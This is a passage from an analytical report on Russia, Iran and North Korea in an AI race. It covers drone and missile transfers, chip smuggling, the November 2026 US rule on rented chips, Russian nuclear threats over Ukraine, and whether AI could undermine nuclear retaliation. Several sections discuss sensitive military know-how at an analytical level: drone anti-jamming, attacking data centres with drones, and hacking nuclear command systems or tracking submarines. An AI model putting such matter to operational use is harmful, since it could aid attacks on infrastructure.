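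| Smuggled AI chips | A state needs them to run a model, stolen or free | Servers to Russia through other countries |
| Copied or stolen models | The buyer skips the cost of training | Free Chinese models, which anyone can download; no known sale of stolen weights |
| Technology that protects a nuclear arsenal | A state with a safer arsenal is harder to coerce | Russian air defence to North Korea (according to sanctions monitors); submarine reactors (press reports only) |

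There is much better evidence about what Russia receives from Iran and North Korea than about what it sends them. Investigators can take apart the wreckage of weapons fired at Ukraine. But Iran and North Korea are closed countries, so most of what outsiders know about the goods Russia sends there comes from officials of hostile governments.

### Iran's drone and Russia's copies

Russia received its first Shahed drones in mid-August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine, according to *From Shahed to Geran* (Bondar and Errera, 2026). On 13 September Ukrainian forces recovered the wreckage of one near Kupiansk. It was Iranian-made but carried a Russian name, Geran-2. About two months later a Russian delegation travelled to Iran to finalise a $1.75 billion deal to build the drone at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan.

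Russia's Alabuga factory began by assembling drones from Iranian parts. In 2023 a second factory, in Izhevsk, started making a version with fewer Iranian parts. It replaced the Iranian engine, a copy of a German design, with a Chinese copy of the same design, and used a Russian satellite receiver and flight controller. Iran had sold Russia the technology it needed to make the drones without Iranian help. By late 2025 Alabuga was making more than 5,000 drones a month, according to Egozi in *What the Other Guys Are Doing*.

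Russia's improvements to the Shahed drone make it harder to protect a building by interfering with the drone's navigation. A Shahed steers partly by faint satellite signals, which a transmitter near the target can drown out or imitate to send the drone off course. A Ukrainian air force official said in early 2026 that such methods stop nearly half the drones in some night attacks. Russia responded with the Kometa, an antenna with several elements that together cancel out signals from the jammer's direction. According to Bondar and Errera, Russian engineers try modifications in combat and put the ones that work into production within weeks.

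A drone that can recognise the ground below it can navigate without satellite signals. One Geran-2 that came down in Ukraine carried an infrared camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer made for robots. CEPA's *How Russian Drone Developers Outpace the West* treats this as a sign of experiments with visual navigation or automatic target recognition, not as proof that Russia has mastered them. Egozi calls the whole production AI-enabled, but recovered circuit boards are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Russia can certainly get the boards. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* found that a smaller Russian drone also uses a Jetson to seek and follow targets.

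The newest model, the Geran-5, has thermal cameras and AI target recognition, according to Ynet's *Iran seeks Russia's jet-powered upgrade of its Shahed drones* (2026). It flies at up to 600 kilometres an hour, about three times as fast as the first Gerans. It carries a 90-kilogram warhead about 1,000 kilometres, far enough to reach the UAE and Bahrain from Iran.

A data centre doesn't move, so an ordinary Shahed with working satellite navigation can already find one. A camera would help mainly where defenders jam the satellite signal, though it might also let the drone pick out the cooling units instead of hitting bare roof. If jamming normally stops half the drones, a new model unaffected by jamming would double the number that reach the guns and interceptors.

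Ferguson (2026) argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that AI will make drone warfare favour the major powers, because controlling huge numbers of drones will take large data centres. He counts Russia among the losers. That may be true of battles between armies, but a raid on one building takes perhaps a hundred drones and software that runs on a small computer.

### Parts for Iran

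By 2026 Russia was also sending drone technology to Iran. US officials said in May that Russia was shipping drone parts across the Caspian Sea (Kulish, MacFarquhar and Barnes, *Long Overlooked, Caspian Sea Provides Strategic Trade Route to Iran*, 2026). The parts probably include Kometa antennas, and Russia may also have sent complete drones, according to Long War Journal's *Russia helps Iran sharpen its sword* (2026). Western analysts suspect that Iran attacked the CIA station in Riyadh in March with Shaheds that had Russian improvements. There seems to be no public evidence that the drones that hit Amazon had such improvements.

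Ynet reported that the US officials did not think the parts had been decisive in the war, but expected further shipments to help Iran rebuild its stock quickly. Western security officials and a person close to the Kremlin told the *Financial Times* that Iran has also asked for the jet-powered Gerans, but nobody has reported a delivery.

China has some influence over whether Iran gets Russia's jet drones. Chinese engines powered these drones, and Chinese parts are still central to the engine Russia now makes itself, according to UNITED24 Media's *Chinese Jet Engines Gave Russia’s Geran Drones a Deadlier Upgrade*. The outlet is Ukrainian and hardly neutral, but Bondar and Errera also found Chinese engines in the older drones from Izhevsk.

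The Caspian route is useful because American warships can't reach it, but it isn't safe. In March 2026 Israel bombed the Iranian port of Bandar Anzali, which RUSI's *The Iran-Israel War Presents a Problem for Russia’s Military Supply Chains* describes as a central point on the route. In July Ukraine's security service said it had hit two cargo ships there with drones. The agency named the ships and then deleted the names, according to Long War Journal's *Russia continues to aid Iran in war with US, Ukraine says* (2026), so their cargo is uncertain.

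### North Korea's shells, missiles and soldiers

The fullest public account of the exchange between Russia and North Korea is the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), which covers events up to April 2025. North Korea began supplying ammunition in September 2023. One of the team's member states says that Russian ships carried as many as 9 million rounds in 49 voyages in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a research group that uses public data, estimates the total at 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds between August 2023 and March 2025, or roughly 7,000 to 9,500 a day. The two figures are hard to compare because the Centre's covers a longer period but fewer types of ammunition.

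North Korea also sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024. The British group Conflict Armament Research examined the remnants of several in Ukraine and identified them by their construction and the Korean lettering on some parts. North Korea sent more than 11,000 soldiers in late 2024 and over 3,000 more between January and March 2025. Both countries admitted the deployment in April 2025, which makes it the best-confirmed part of the exchange.

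What Russia sent in return is less certain, because most claims come from a single unnamed member state of the Monitoring Team. The reported transfers include jamming equipment and at least one Pantsir, a vehicle that shoots down aircraft, drones and cruise missiles. Researchers using satellite images counted 43 visits by North Korean tankers to a Russian oil terminal between March and October 2024. They estimated that the tankers collected more than a million barrels, twice what the UN allows North Korea in a year.

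Russia also opened rouble accounts for two North Korean banks under UN sanctions. RUSI's *Russia is Now Actively Funding North Korea’s Nuclear Programme* argues that the money pays for warheads. That is plausible, since a government can move money between budgets, but nobody outside the government can trace it. Moscow also helped North Korea in March 2024 by vetoing the renewal of the UN panel that investigated sanctions violations.

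Information may matter more to an AI race than anything else these countries exchange for arms. According to the Monitoring Team, Russia told North Korea how North Korean missiles performed, and their guidance improved. Reuters, citing Ukrainian sources, reported in February 2025 that the missiles had previously missed their targets by one to three kilometres but were now landing within 50 to 100 metres.

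A conventional missile needs more accuracy to hit a factory than a nuclear warhead needs to hit a city. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips require, and many of their main plants are within 150 kilometres of the North Korean border. An attack on these plants would probably start a war on the peninsula, so it is a realistic option only for a government that already expects war. It would damage AI development more than any Iranian attack in the Gulf could.

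Air defence makes North Korea's 60 or so warheads a little harder to destroy, but one Pantsir protects only a small area. A nuclear-powered missile submarine would help much more, because an attacker would have to find it at sea. The Monitoring Team lists no submarine technology among the things Russia has provided in return. In September 2025 South Korean media, citing intelligence sources, reported that Russia had supplied two or three reactor modules from retired submarines, but the South Korean government did not confirm it. North Korea published photographs of a large submarine hull that December. The photographs do not show whether the submarine has a reactor or where a reactor might have come from.

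### Chips and models for Russia

Western sanctions prohibit selling Russia advanced AI chips, so Russia gets them through middlemen. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company, Shreya Life Sciences, had exported 1,111 Dell servers to Russia in five months, for about $300 million. At eight AI chips per server, the shipments could have contained nearly 8,900 chips.

An anonymous expert associated with Sber, the bank behind GigaChat, said the bank had obtained 9,000 chips in the first three years of the war, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Russia, With Tokens*. Microsoft bought about 500,000 in 2024. The rough estimate used for North Korea assumed that 40 chips could run 100 copies of a stolen frontier model, so 9,000 suitable chips could run 22,500 copies. Russia could do a great deal of hacking with 22,500 copies, but it could not keep up with a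 laboratory that runs hundreds of thousands of copies while training new models.

The chips that guide drones are less advanced than those in data centres, and buyers can get them more easily on the grey market. This is one reason Russia has put its limited AI money into weapons. It also means controls on data-centre chips do little to stop autonomous drones.

Russia benefits from Chinese AI mainly through open-weight models, which it can download without any agreement. The two countries also began working more closely on AI in early 2025, but there seems to be no public record of a Chinese company giving Russia an unreleased frontier model or renting it enough chips to train one.

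China has good reasons to limit what it shares with Russia. It is short of advanced chips itself. It also has to assume that secrets it shares may reach the United States, because American intelligence predicted the 2022 invasion of Ukraine in detail, which suggests that it had sources high in the Russian government. Russia distrusts China too. Leaked documents, said to come from Russian counterintelligence, describe fears of Chinese spying, and Putin wants AI that no foreign government can switch off.

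According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, Russia is likely to accept more dependence on China if AI keeps improving quickly, and to favour its own models if progress stalls. Progress has not stalled, yet Sber released a new flagship model in November 2026, so Moscow seems to be trying to avoid the choice by using foreign models while funding its own.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

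A company that cannot import a chip can rent one in another country and use it over the internet. US export controls mostly allowed this until November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the change in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). American regulators had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert by the law firm Wiley.

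Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to provide advanced chips that they know a data centre will use to give "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in countries under a US arms embargo. The rule is aimed mainly at China, but the embargoed countries also include Russia, North Korea and Iran. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also applies to subsidiaries whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of these countries, and to chips that are transferred or put to a new use after the original sale. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

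"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, in one data centre or several that work as one. This limit would block a Russian company from training a large model on rented chips, but it would not stop anyone from renting the 40 chips needed to run a stolen model. A customer could also stay under the limit by renting several hundred chips in each of a few unconnected data centres.

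The rule also depends on what the supplier knows, so a front company in Dubai or Singapore could still hide a Russian parent. North Korea's remote workers have shown how well false identities can work. The direct effect on Sber is probably small, since Sber has been under full US sanctions since 2022 and few large cloud companies would have risked serving it.

Smuggling may become harder. Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also require a licence, unless the buyer is American-owned. The US government thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted from these five countries. India, the source of the Dell servers, is not among them. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

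The larger effect on Russia could come through China. If Chinese companies lose much of their rented computing power, they will have even less to spare for Russian partners, and their free models may improve more slowly. All three states would then fall further behind, even if they kept all their own chips.

### What Russia and North Korea did for Iran

This trade does not make the three states a bloc. Russia and North Korea signed a treaty in June 2024 that promises military help if either is attacked, and North Korea cited it to explain why its soldiers were fighting in Russia. Under Russia's January 2025 treaty with Iran, each side promises only not to help the aggressor if the other is attacked.

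During the twelve-day war of June 2025, Russia condemned the attacks on Iran and offered to mediate, but sent no forces. Afterwards it signed a deal to build eight nuclear power plants in Iran and reportedly agreed to supply 500 shoulder-fired launchers and 2,500 anti-aircraft missiles by 2029. These missiles can reach only low-flying aircraft, so they would not have stopped the American bombers that struck Iran during the war.

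Russia did more to help Iran in the 2026 war but again stayed out of the fighting. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff confirmed that Russia was helping Iran. The Middle East Institute's *Russia's Wartime Support for Iran* (2026) cites Ukraine's claim that Russian satellites photographed bases on Diego Garcia and in Turkey and Qatar that Iran later attacked. NBC News reported in August, citing a European government document, that Russia has also sent TNT, ammunition and drone parts.

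Iran needed long-range air defences because Israel and the United States had wrecked its own, but there is no public evidence that Russia or China intends to supply them. Sources differ on fighter jet deliveries. The Middle East Institute wrote in June that they were continuing, but Long War Journal found in August that Iran had still not received the Su-35s it had been expecting since 2022.

North Korea seems to have done even less. It helped Iran build missiles in the 1980s and 1990s, and it condemned the strikes of June 2025, but no public evidence shows that it sent weapons or soldiers in either war.

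It was in Russia's interest to give Iran only limited help. The fighting raised the price of Russian oil and used up American Patriot missiles that Ukraine wanted, and Moscow could prolong those benefits by sending satellite images and a few shiploads of parts, whether or not Iran won. American planners therefore have little reason to expect the three states to attack together on Iran's behalf.

The technology is still likely to spread, because a buyer can keep using what it bought long after the partnership has weakened. Russia kept building Iranian-designed Shahed drones when it hardly needed Iran any more. A North Korean submarine with a Russian reactor would be just as hard to find if the two governments fell out.

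The wars against Iran are also an imperfect guide to an AI race. American bombs on Iran did not endanger the governments in Moscow or Pyongyang, so both could stand aside. An American AI that might disarm every rival would threaten all three governments, and Russia would then have its own reasons to give Iran the jet drones or North Korea the reactor.

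## Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best recent evidence of how nuclear threats can help a country that is otherwise weaker than its opponents. In October 2026 Putin said that Russia would face an enemy twice its size in a war with NATO, and he called Russia's weapons a "competitive advantage", according to The Straits Times' *World living through a dangerous moment, says Putin* (2026). Russia would be in much the same position in an AI race, weaker than its rivals but armed with nuclear weapons.

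### The theory of brinkmanship

A threat to start a nuclear war against a country that can retaliate in kind is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling proposed a way around this, the "threat that leaves something to chance". A leader can take steps, such as putting forces on alert, that make war more likely to start through a mistake or a chain of reprisals, without promising to start one. The opponent then has to decide whether the dispute is worth the risk.

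Suppose that a government would lose S by giving way and C in a nuclear war, and that the other side will back down if there is no war. Standing firm then makes sense as long as the probability of war is below S/C. A government that thinks nuclear war would be 1,000 times as bad as giving way will accept a risk of up to 0.1 percent. One that thinks it would be only 50 times as bad will accept up to 2 percent, so it can keep raising the risk until the first government gives way. This is the reasoning behind the claim that the side with more at stake prevails.

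No government can measure these quantities, and each has a reason to exaggerate how much it cares. *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (Perkovich 2026) adds that leaders who make nuclear threats exploit the horror of nuclear war more than any calculation of risk. People may therefore give way sooner than such a calculation would predict.

Schelling also distinguished between deterrence, which is meant to keep an opponent from starting something, and compellence, which is meant to make it stop or undo something. Compellence is usually harder because the opponent has to back down in public.

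### The alert of February 2022

When Putin announced the invasion on 24 February 2022, he warned that anyone who got in Russia's way would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later he ordered Russia's strategic nuclear forces to a higher state of readiness. He wanted other countries to stay out of the war, but he did not say what kinds of help to Ukraine would count as interference.

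The United States tried to avoid provoking Russia. It postponed a routine test of a long-range missile, and the Pentagon rejected a Polish plan to give Ukraine MiG-29 fighters, saying that Russia might see this as escalation. President Biden refused to send troops or enforce a no-fly zone, and said that direct conflict between NATO and Russia would be World War III. France responded more firmly. According to Perkovich, President Macron sent two extra nuclear-armed submarines to sea in March without announcing it, but intending Russia to notice.

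The alert cannot be the main reason American troops stayed out, because Biden had already ruled out sending them by the end of December 2021. Russia's arsenal probably influenced that decision, but it would have done so even if Putin had said nothing.

Perkovich suggests judging a nuclear statement by whether it comes from the leader who can order a launch, whether it makes a clear demand, whether the country's losses meet the conditions for nuclear use in its doctrine, and whether the country has to act at once. He classes the February alert as a gesture, frightening but not urgent, and counts only one serious threat, which came that autumn. The broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats by the end of 2024.

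### The scare of autumn 2022

In September 2022 Ukraine routed Russian forces in the Kharkiv region and threatened them around Kherson. On 21 September Putin said Russia would use all its weapons to defend its territory and added, "This is not a bluff." Nine days later he annexed four Ukrainian regions, including large areas that Russia did not control. In effect, he was demanding that Ukraine stop its advance and that the West accept the new borders.

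US intelligence agencies took this threat much more seriously, partly because of intercepted Russian military communications. According to Perkovich, they told Biden the chance of nuclear use was up to 50 percent if Russian lines collapsed and Russia's hold on Crimea was in doubt. American officials privately warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences, but kept sending weapons to Ukraine. China and India probably put pressure on Putin too, though CSIS's *Why Russia Is Changing Its Nuclear Doctrine Now* reports this only as a common belief.

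In late October Putin played down the threat, saying of Russia's earlier statements, "All we did was hint". Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson in November, six weeks after annexing the region around it, and did not use nuclear weapons. In 2024 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said he thought there had been a genuine risk in autumn 2022 that Russia would use them.

Podvig (2026), in *The limits of nuclear threats*, is less sure that Russia considered nuclear use at all. Russia's doctrine allowed it to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons only if the state's existence was in danger. Russia's annexation of occupied Ukrainian land looked like an attempt to make losing that land count as such a danger, but hardly any other country recognised the annexation.

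The retreat does not show that Putin was bluffing. The 50 percent estimate applied only if Russian lines collapsed and Crimea was at risk. Russia withdrew its troops across the Dnipro in fairly good order, and Ukraine never came close to retaking Crimea.

### The new doctrine and the Oreshnik

For much of 2024 Ukraine asked for permission to fire ATACMS, American missiles with a range of up to 300 kilometres, at targets deep inside Russia. In September Putin said this would put NATO countries at war with Russia, and he announced a change to Russia's nuclear doctrine. Biden gave permission in November anyway. American officials explained the decision mainly as a response to North Korea sending soldiers to fight for Russia.

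Ukraine fired the missiles into Russia on 19 November, and Putin signed the new doctrine the same day. The doctrine allows nuclear use if a conventional attack creates "a critical threat" to Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity, a lower threshold than danger to the state's existence. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear country that has a nuclear country's support as a joint attack by both. Podvig doubts that the change makes a nuclear threat over unrecognised territory more convincing.

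On 21 November Russia hit the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with an Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear warheads but carried none that day. Putin said Russia had the right to strike military sites in countries that let Ukraine use their weapons against it. The White House said it saw no reason to change its nuclear posture, and Ukraine kept firing ATACMS.

Russia had told Washington about the launch roughly half an hour in advance, so that American officers would not mistake it for a nuclear attack. The warning was sensible, but it also removed much of the risk that Schelling thought made such threats work.

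The Russian foreign policy expert Sergey Karaganov wanted to go much further and proposed limited nuclear strikes on Western Europe to make the West afraid again. Putin and other Russian experts rejected the idea, according to CISAC's *How credible is Russia’s evolving nuclear doctrine?*.

### Weapon tests and the end of New START

Putin avoided nuclear brinkmanship for about half of 2025, while he hoped for a good relationship with President Trump. In *Putin returns to brinksmanship after new US sanctions*, Baev (2025) interpreted the end of this restraint in October as a sign that the hope was fading. On 26 October, Russia announced a successful test of the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

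Putin wanted to revive plans for a summit with Trump in Budapest, which had fallen through because Russia rejected a ceasefire, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Nuclear Means Come to Front of Putin’s Long-War Strategy*. Trump appeared to dismiss the test, but a few days later he ordered the United States to restart nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, the Washington Examiner's *Putin’s touting of weapons tests is his latest ‘strategic PR message’* reported. The order was vague, but it was not the return to summit planning that Putin had wanted.

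In September 2025, Russia also proposed that it and the United States keep to the main limits of New START for a year after the treaty expired, though without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. But Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Washington had still not replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

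Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that the two countries had agreed to follow the treaty's main provisions for another six months. Trump publicly refused an extension and called for a new treaty (Aris, *Trump shoots down Putin’s offer to restart missile control deal talks*, 2026). His administration wanted China to take part as well (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, 2026). Russia promised to act responsibly but threatened "decisive" measures if anyone endangered its security, DW reported.

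New START had limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Without it, either side is free to load stored warheads onto its existing missiles, and neither has a right to inspect the other's.

### Kaliningrad and the Shenzhen summit

Russia made one of its most specific threats in late September 2026. It told NATO in a diplomatic note that it would be ready to use nuclear weapons if member countries tried to isolate Kaliningrad, a Russian region between Poland and Lithuania. The note also mentioned strikes on "decision-making centers" in NATO countries, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Sends Nuclear Warning to NATO as Tensions Rise in the Baltic* (2026). NATO replied that its activities did not threaten Russian territory. Putin repeated the threat on 1 October.

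NATO has not blockaded Kaliningrad, but there is no public evidence that it was planning to, so the threat may not have prevented anything. Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* argues that Putin does not want a nuclear war and is raising the threat to bully other countries.

Putin, Trump and China's president Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way talks on cutting arsenals because its own is much smaller. The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks with Washington alone or with both countries,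 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported.

Four days after the summit, former president Dmitry Medvedev said that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia was considering a nuclear strike. He added that Russia takes proportionality into account (Sanders, 2026, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*). Medvedev cannot order a launch, and saying that opponents have crossed a red line without suffering a nuclear strike makes the next red line less frightening.

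### What the threats achieved

NATO has not fought Russia directly, which is the outcome Moscow most wanted. But NATO governments already had little wish to fight a nuclear power, so Russia's arsenal probably explains more of their restraint than Putin's threats do.

The threats had a clearer effect on the timing of aid. In July 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States was withholding ATACMS missiles partly to avoid heading towards a third world war. The table shows how long Ukraine waited for some of what it asked for.

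| Weapon or permission | When Ukraine got it | Months after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| HIMARS rocket launchers | June 2022 | 4 |
| Leopard 2 tanks | February 2023 | 12 |
| ATACMS missiles | October 2023 | 20 |
| F-16 fighters | August 2024 | 30 |
| Permission to fire ATACMS deep into Russia | November 2024 | 33 |

Fear of escalation explains only part of these delays. American officials also said they had few ATACMS to spare, and F-16 pilots needed months of training.

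CISAC's *Russia, nuclear threats, and nuclear signaling* concludes that Russia's nuclear threats slowed decisions about sending arms to Ukraine but did not stop the deliveries. Blank (2025), in *Vladimir Putin’s endless nuclear threats are a sign of Russian weakness*, calls the threats a partial success. Desyatnikov (2026), in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, thinks they limited American military support under Biden but had backfired by late October 2025, when they failed to intimidate Trump.

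Podvig argues that the threats failed as coercion and that the war showed nuclear weapons to be essentially unusable. He gives much of the credit to international pressure, such as the G20 declaration of November 2022 that called even the threat of nuclear use "inadmissible". That pressure may have mattered, but Russia also had a military reason for restraint once its front line had stabilised.

These scholars disagree partly because they use different standards. Russia did not get most of what it demanded, which supports Podvig, but Western governments acted more slowly than they otherwise would have, which supports Blank. Blank's standard is more useful for an AI race because a spoiler can do harm just by causing delay.

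The war is a poor test of the claim that the side with more at stake prevails. Russia probably cared more about Ukraine than the United States did, yet it could not stop American aid. But Ukraine had even more at stake than Russia, and it did the fighting. Russia also seldom created the kind of risk Schelling described. Perkovich notes that after nearly every reported threat, Western officials said they had seen no preparations for nuclear use.

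### Could an AI lead be a red line?

A credible nuclear threat needs a trigger that both sides can see, a demand that the opponent can meet, and stakes high enough to make nuclear war thinkable. The threat over Kaliningrad meets all three conditions because a blockade would be obvious within hours, NATO can comply by doing nothing, and the region is Russian territory.

An AI project has no obvious point that would trigger a nuclear response. AI companies keep their strongest models to themselves for a time, so Moscow might learn of a breakthrough late or not at all. Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show what its chips are computing. AI also improves gradually, much as Western aid to Ukraine grew gradually. No single delivery of tanks or fighters was worth a nuclear war to Russia, and Moscow would find it just as hard to decide which new model justified one. A military use of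 AI, such as the submarine-hunting drones in *AI 2027*, would be a clearer trigger.

Demanding that the United States stop developing advanced AI would also be a problem, because the work is already under way and Russia would have to compel it to stop rather than deter it from starting. In a 2017 book on nuclear coercion, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear-armed states were no better than others at compelling their opponents. Even if Washington agreed to stop, it would struggle to prove that every American laboratory had done so. It could more easily accept a narrower demand, such as a ban on AI-guided submarine hunting or a place for Russia in AI talks.

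Advanced AI could raise the stakes for Russia higher than they ever were in Ukraine. If Russia's leaders believed that American AI would soon be able to disarm them, they might think the survival of the state was in question. But the revised nuclear doctrine mostly concerns attacks, and another country's lead in AI is not an attack. An AI-run cyberattack that threatened to stop Russia's nuclear forces from retaliating would fit the doctrine's conditions for nuclear use much better.

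The United States would have more at stake too. When Washington delayed weapons for Ukraine, Ukrainians suffered most of the harm. But if it slowed its own AI companies, it could lose its lead over China, so a president would probably accept a higher risk of war before conceding. In the arithmetic above, S would rise for both governments, and Russia might have no advantage in resolve.

Timing would make the threat even less credible. A nuclear war would destroy Russia immediately, while the danger from American AI might be months away or might never come. Russian leaders would have reason to wait for better evidence, even though they could lose the chance to act by waiting.

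There seems to be no public record of a Russian leader threatening nuclear use over foreign AI, though some Russian nationalists worry about the technology. In June 2026 the businessman Konstantin Malofeev presented a non-government report that lists AI among the threats to Russia and describes a future in which Western AI controls technology by 2050, according to Meduza's *Orthodox oligarch Konstantin Malofeev presents Russia’s future scenarios at economic forum*. The report's "positive" scenario includes the use of nuclear weapons, but alongside victory in Ukraine rather than as a response to AI.

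The war in Ukraine suggests that Washington would respond to such a threat from Russia by becoming more cautious without giving in. It might postpone a particular military use of AI or open talks with Moscow while US companies continued training new models.

### North Korea's lower threshold

North Korea's published conditions for nuclear use are looser than Russia's. A law from September 2022 allows it to strike first if it judges that an attack, nuclear or not, on its leadership or nuclear command is imminent. The law also calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. That resembles Schelling's threat, because the leader would not control part of the decision. Outsiders don't know whether North Korea has given its forces such orders.

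A cyberattack on the command system, or a technical fault that looked like one, might meet these conditions, but a foreign lead in AI would not. North Korea also has more reason than Russia to fire early because its arsenal is small. A mistake during a crisis is therefore a greater danger than a deliberate ultimatum to American AI companies.

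## Whether AI could destroy Russia's ability to retaliate

A Russian nuclear threat over AI would deter the United States only while Russia could still retaliate after an American attack. If AI let the United States destroy nearly all of Russia's nuclear weapons at once, Russia could no longer block American actions with such a threat, and scenario writers would be right to leave Russia out.

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) presents a dilemma. If deterrence survives AGI, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world, because other nuclear powers could still destroy the winner. If AGI threatens deterrence, those powers will do dangerous things to restore it, and if they fail, the fear of retaliation will no longer keep the peace. Goldstein and Salib do not claim to know which is more likely. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that superintelligent AI could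 find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib think he could be right, but they point out that nuclear weapons are old, fairly simple machines, and the weapons themselves have no network connection for a hacker to use.

Even if Russia's deterrent survives, it can prevent only a narrow range of actions by other countries. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States did not have enough at stake to risk a nuclear war. For the same reason, Goldstein and Salib expect a country with AGI to win more wars in third countries while leaving its nuclear-armed rivals alone.

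Strategists call an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons a counterforce strike. A state that could disarm all its rivals this way would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could dominate even nuclear powers. According to Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, the attacker would have to keep Russia from launching its missiles on warning of an attack, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept any surviving missiles, all at the same time. The attacker's leaders would also have to be willing to start a nuclear war. Pimpale thinks only the United States and China could attempt this, and treats Russia purely as a target.

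### Striking before Russia can launch

Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons when sensors report an attack, before it lands. Russia's missiles in silos and on submarines can launch within minutes, according to Kristensen and colleagues, and a missile from an American silo takes about 30 minutes to arrive. In that time Russia would have to detect the attack, inform its leaders, get a decision, send the orders and get its missiles clear of the silos. An attacker could stop Russia from launching on warning by delaying any one of these steps long enough.

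Most of the ways to destroy Russia's ability to retaliate need no AI. Pimpale calculates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a technical assessment, that missiles fired on low trajectories from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets within 10 minutes. The strategists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press assumed in 2006 that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand reports of an attack and respond. Pimpale roughly estimates that killing those leaders might delay a response by another 10 minutes, but it would also leave nobody who could surrender. AI would help most with hacking, by finding flaws in the software that carries warnings and orders.

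A hacker trying to stop Russia from retaliating would face several obstacles. Many of Russia's nuclear command systems have no connection to the internet and have backups that work differently. Buried cables link silos to their commanders, and adding more of them is cheap. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Sam Winter-Levy pointed out that hackers would have to test their malware on a model of the Russian network, which would be only as good as their knowledge of a very secret system. If Russia discovered the hackers in its real network, it might conclude that a nuclear attack had begun.

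The attack would also have to be very large. Lieber and Press counted 799 targets in Russia and calculated that destroying them would take 2,890 warheads. The United States now deploys around 1,770, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. More accurate missiles would reduce the number needed, but the US Navy would still have to send extra submarines to sea over several weeks without alarming Moscow.

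### Finding the submarines

Two of Russia's 13 missile submarines are usually in maintenance, and Pimpale expects only a handful to be at sea in peacetime. The rest sit in port, where satellites can see them. According to Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), those at sea probably stay in the Barents and Kara seas in the north and the Sea of Okhotsk in the Pacific. These waters are close enough to Russia for its aircraft, mines and attack submarines to protect them.

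Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Nuclear submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally collide underwater. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors and find patterns that people miss. Satellite radar can sometimes detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and lasers on satellites can detect submarines down to about 200 metres. Once a navy had found a submarine, underwater drones might follow it.

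Each of these methods has a physical limit. The lasers do not work through cloud, and neither lasers nor radar can find a submarine under sea ice, which covers much of Russia's northern waters for part of the year. A deep, slow submarine leaves little wake. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the effect falls with the cube of distance, so a sensor must be eight times as sensitive to double its range. Better software helps only up to a point, because a system tuned to catch fainter signals also produces more false alarms. Russia could cause more false alarms by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or by sending out drones that imitate them, as Modern War Institute suggests.

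Experts disagree about how easy missile submarines will become to find. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examines quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and concludes that only AI applied to passive sonar (listening without sending out sound) would improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades highly unlikely. Stefanick expects these submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because a navy can install and repair sensors more easily near its own coast than near an enemy's. Pimpale thinks a country with a strong enough AI lead could locate most enemy submarines within two to four years.

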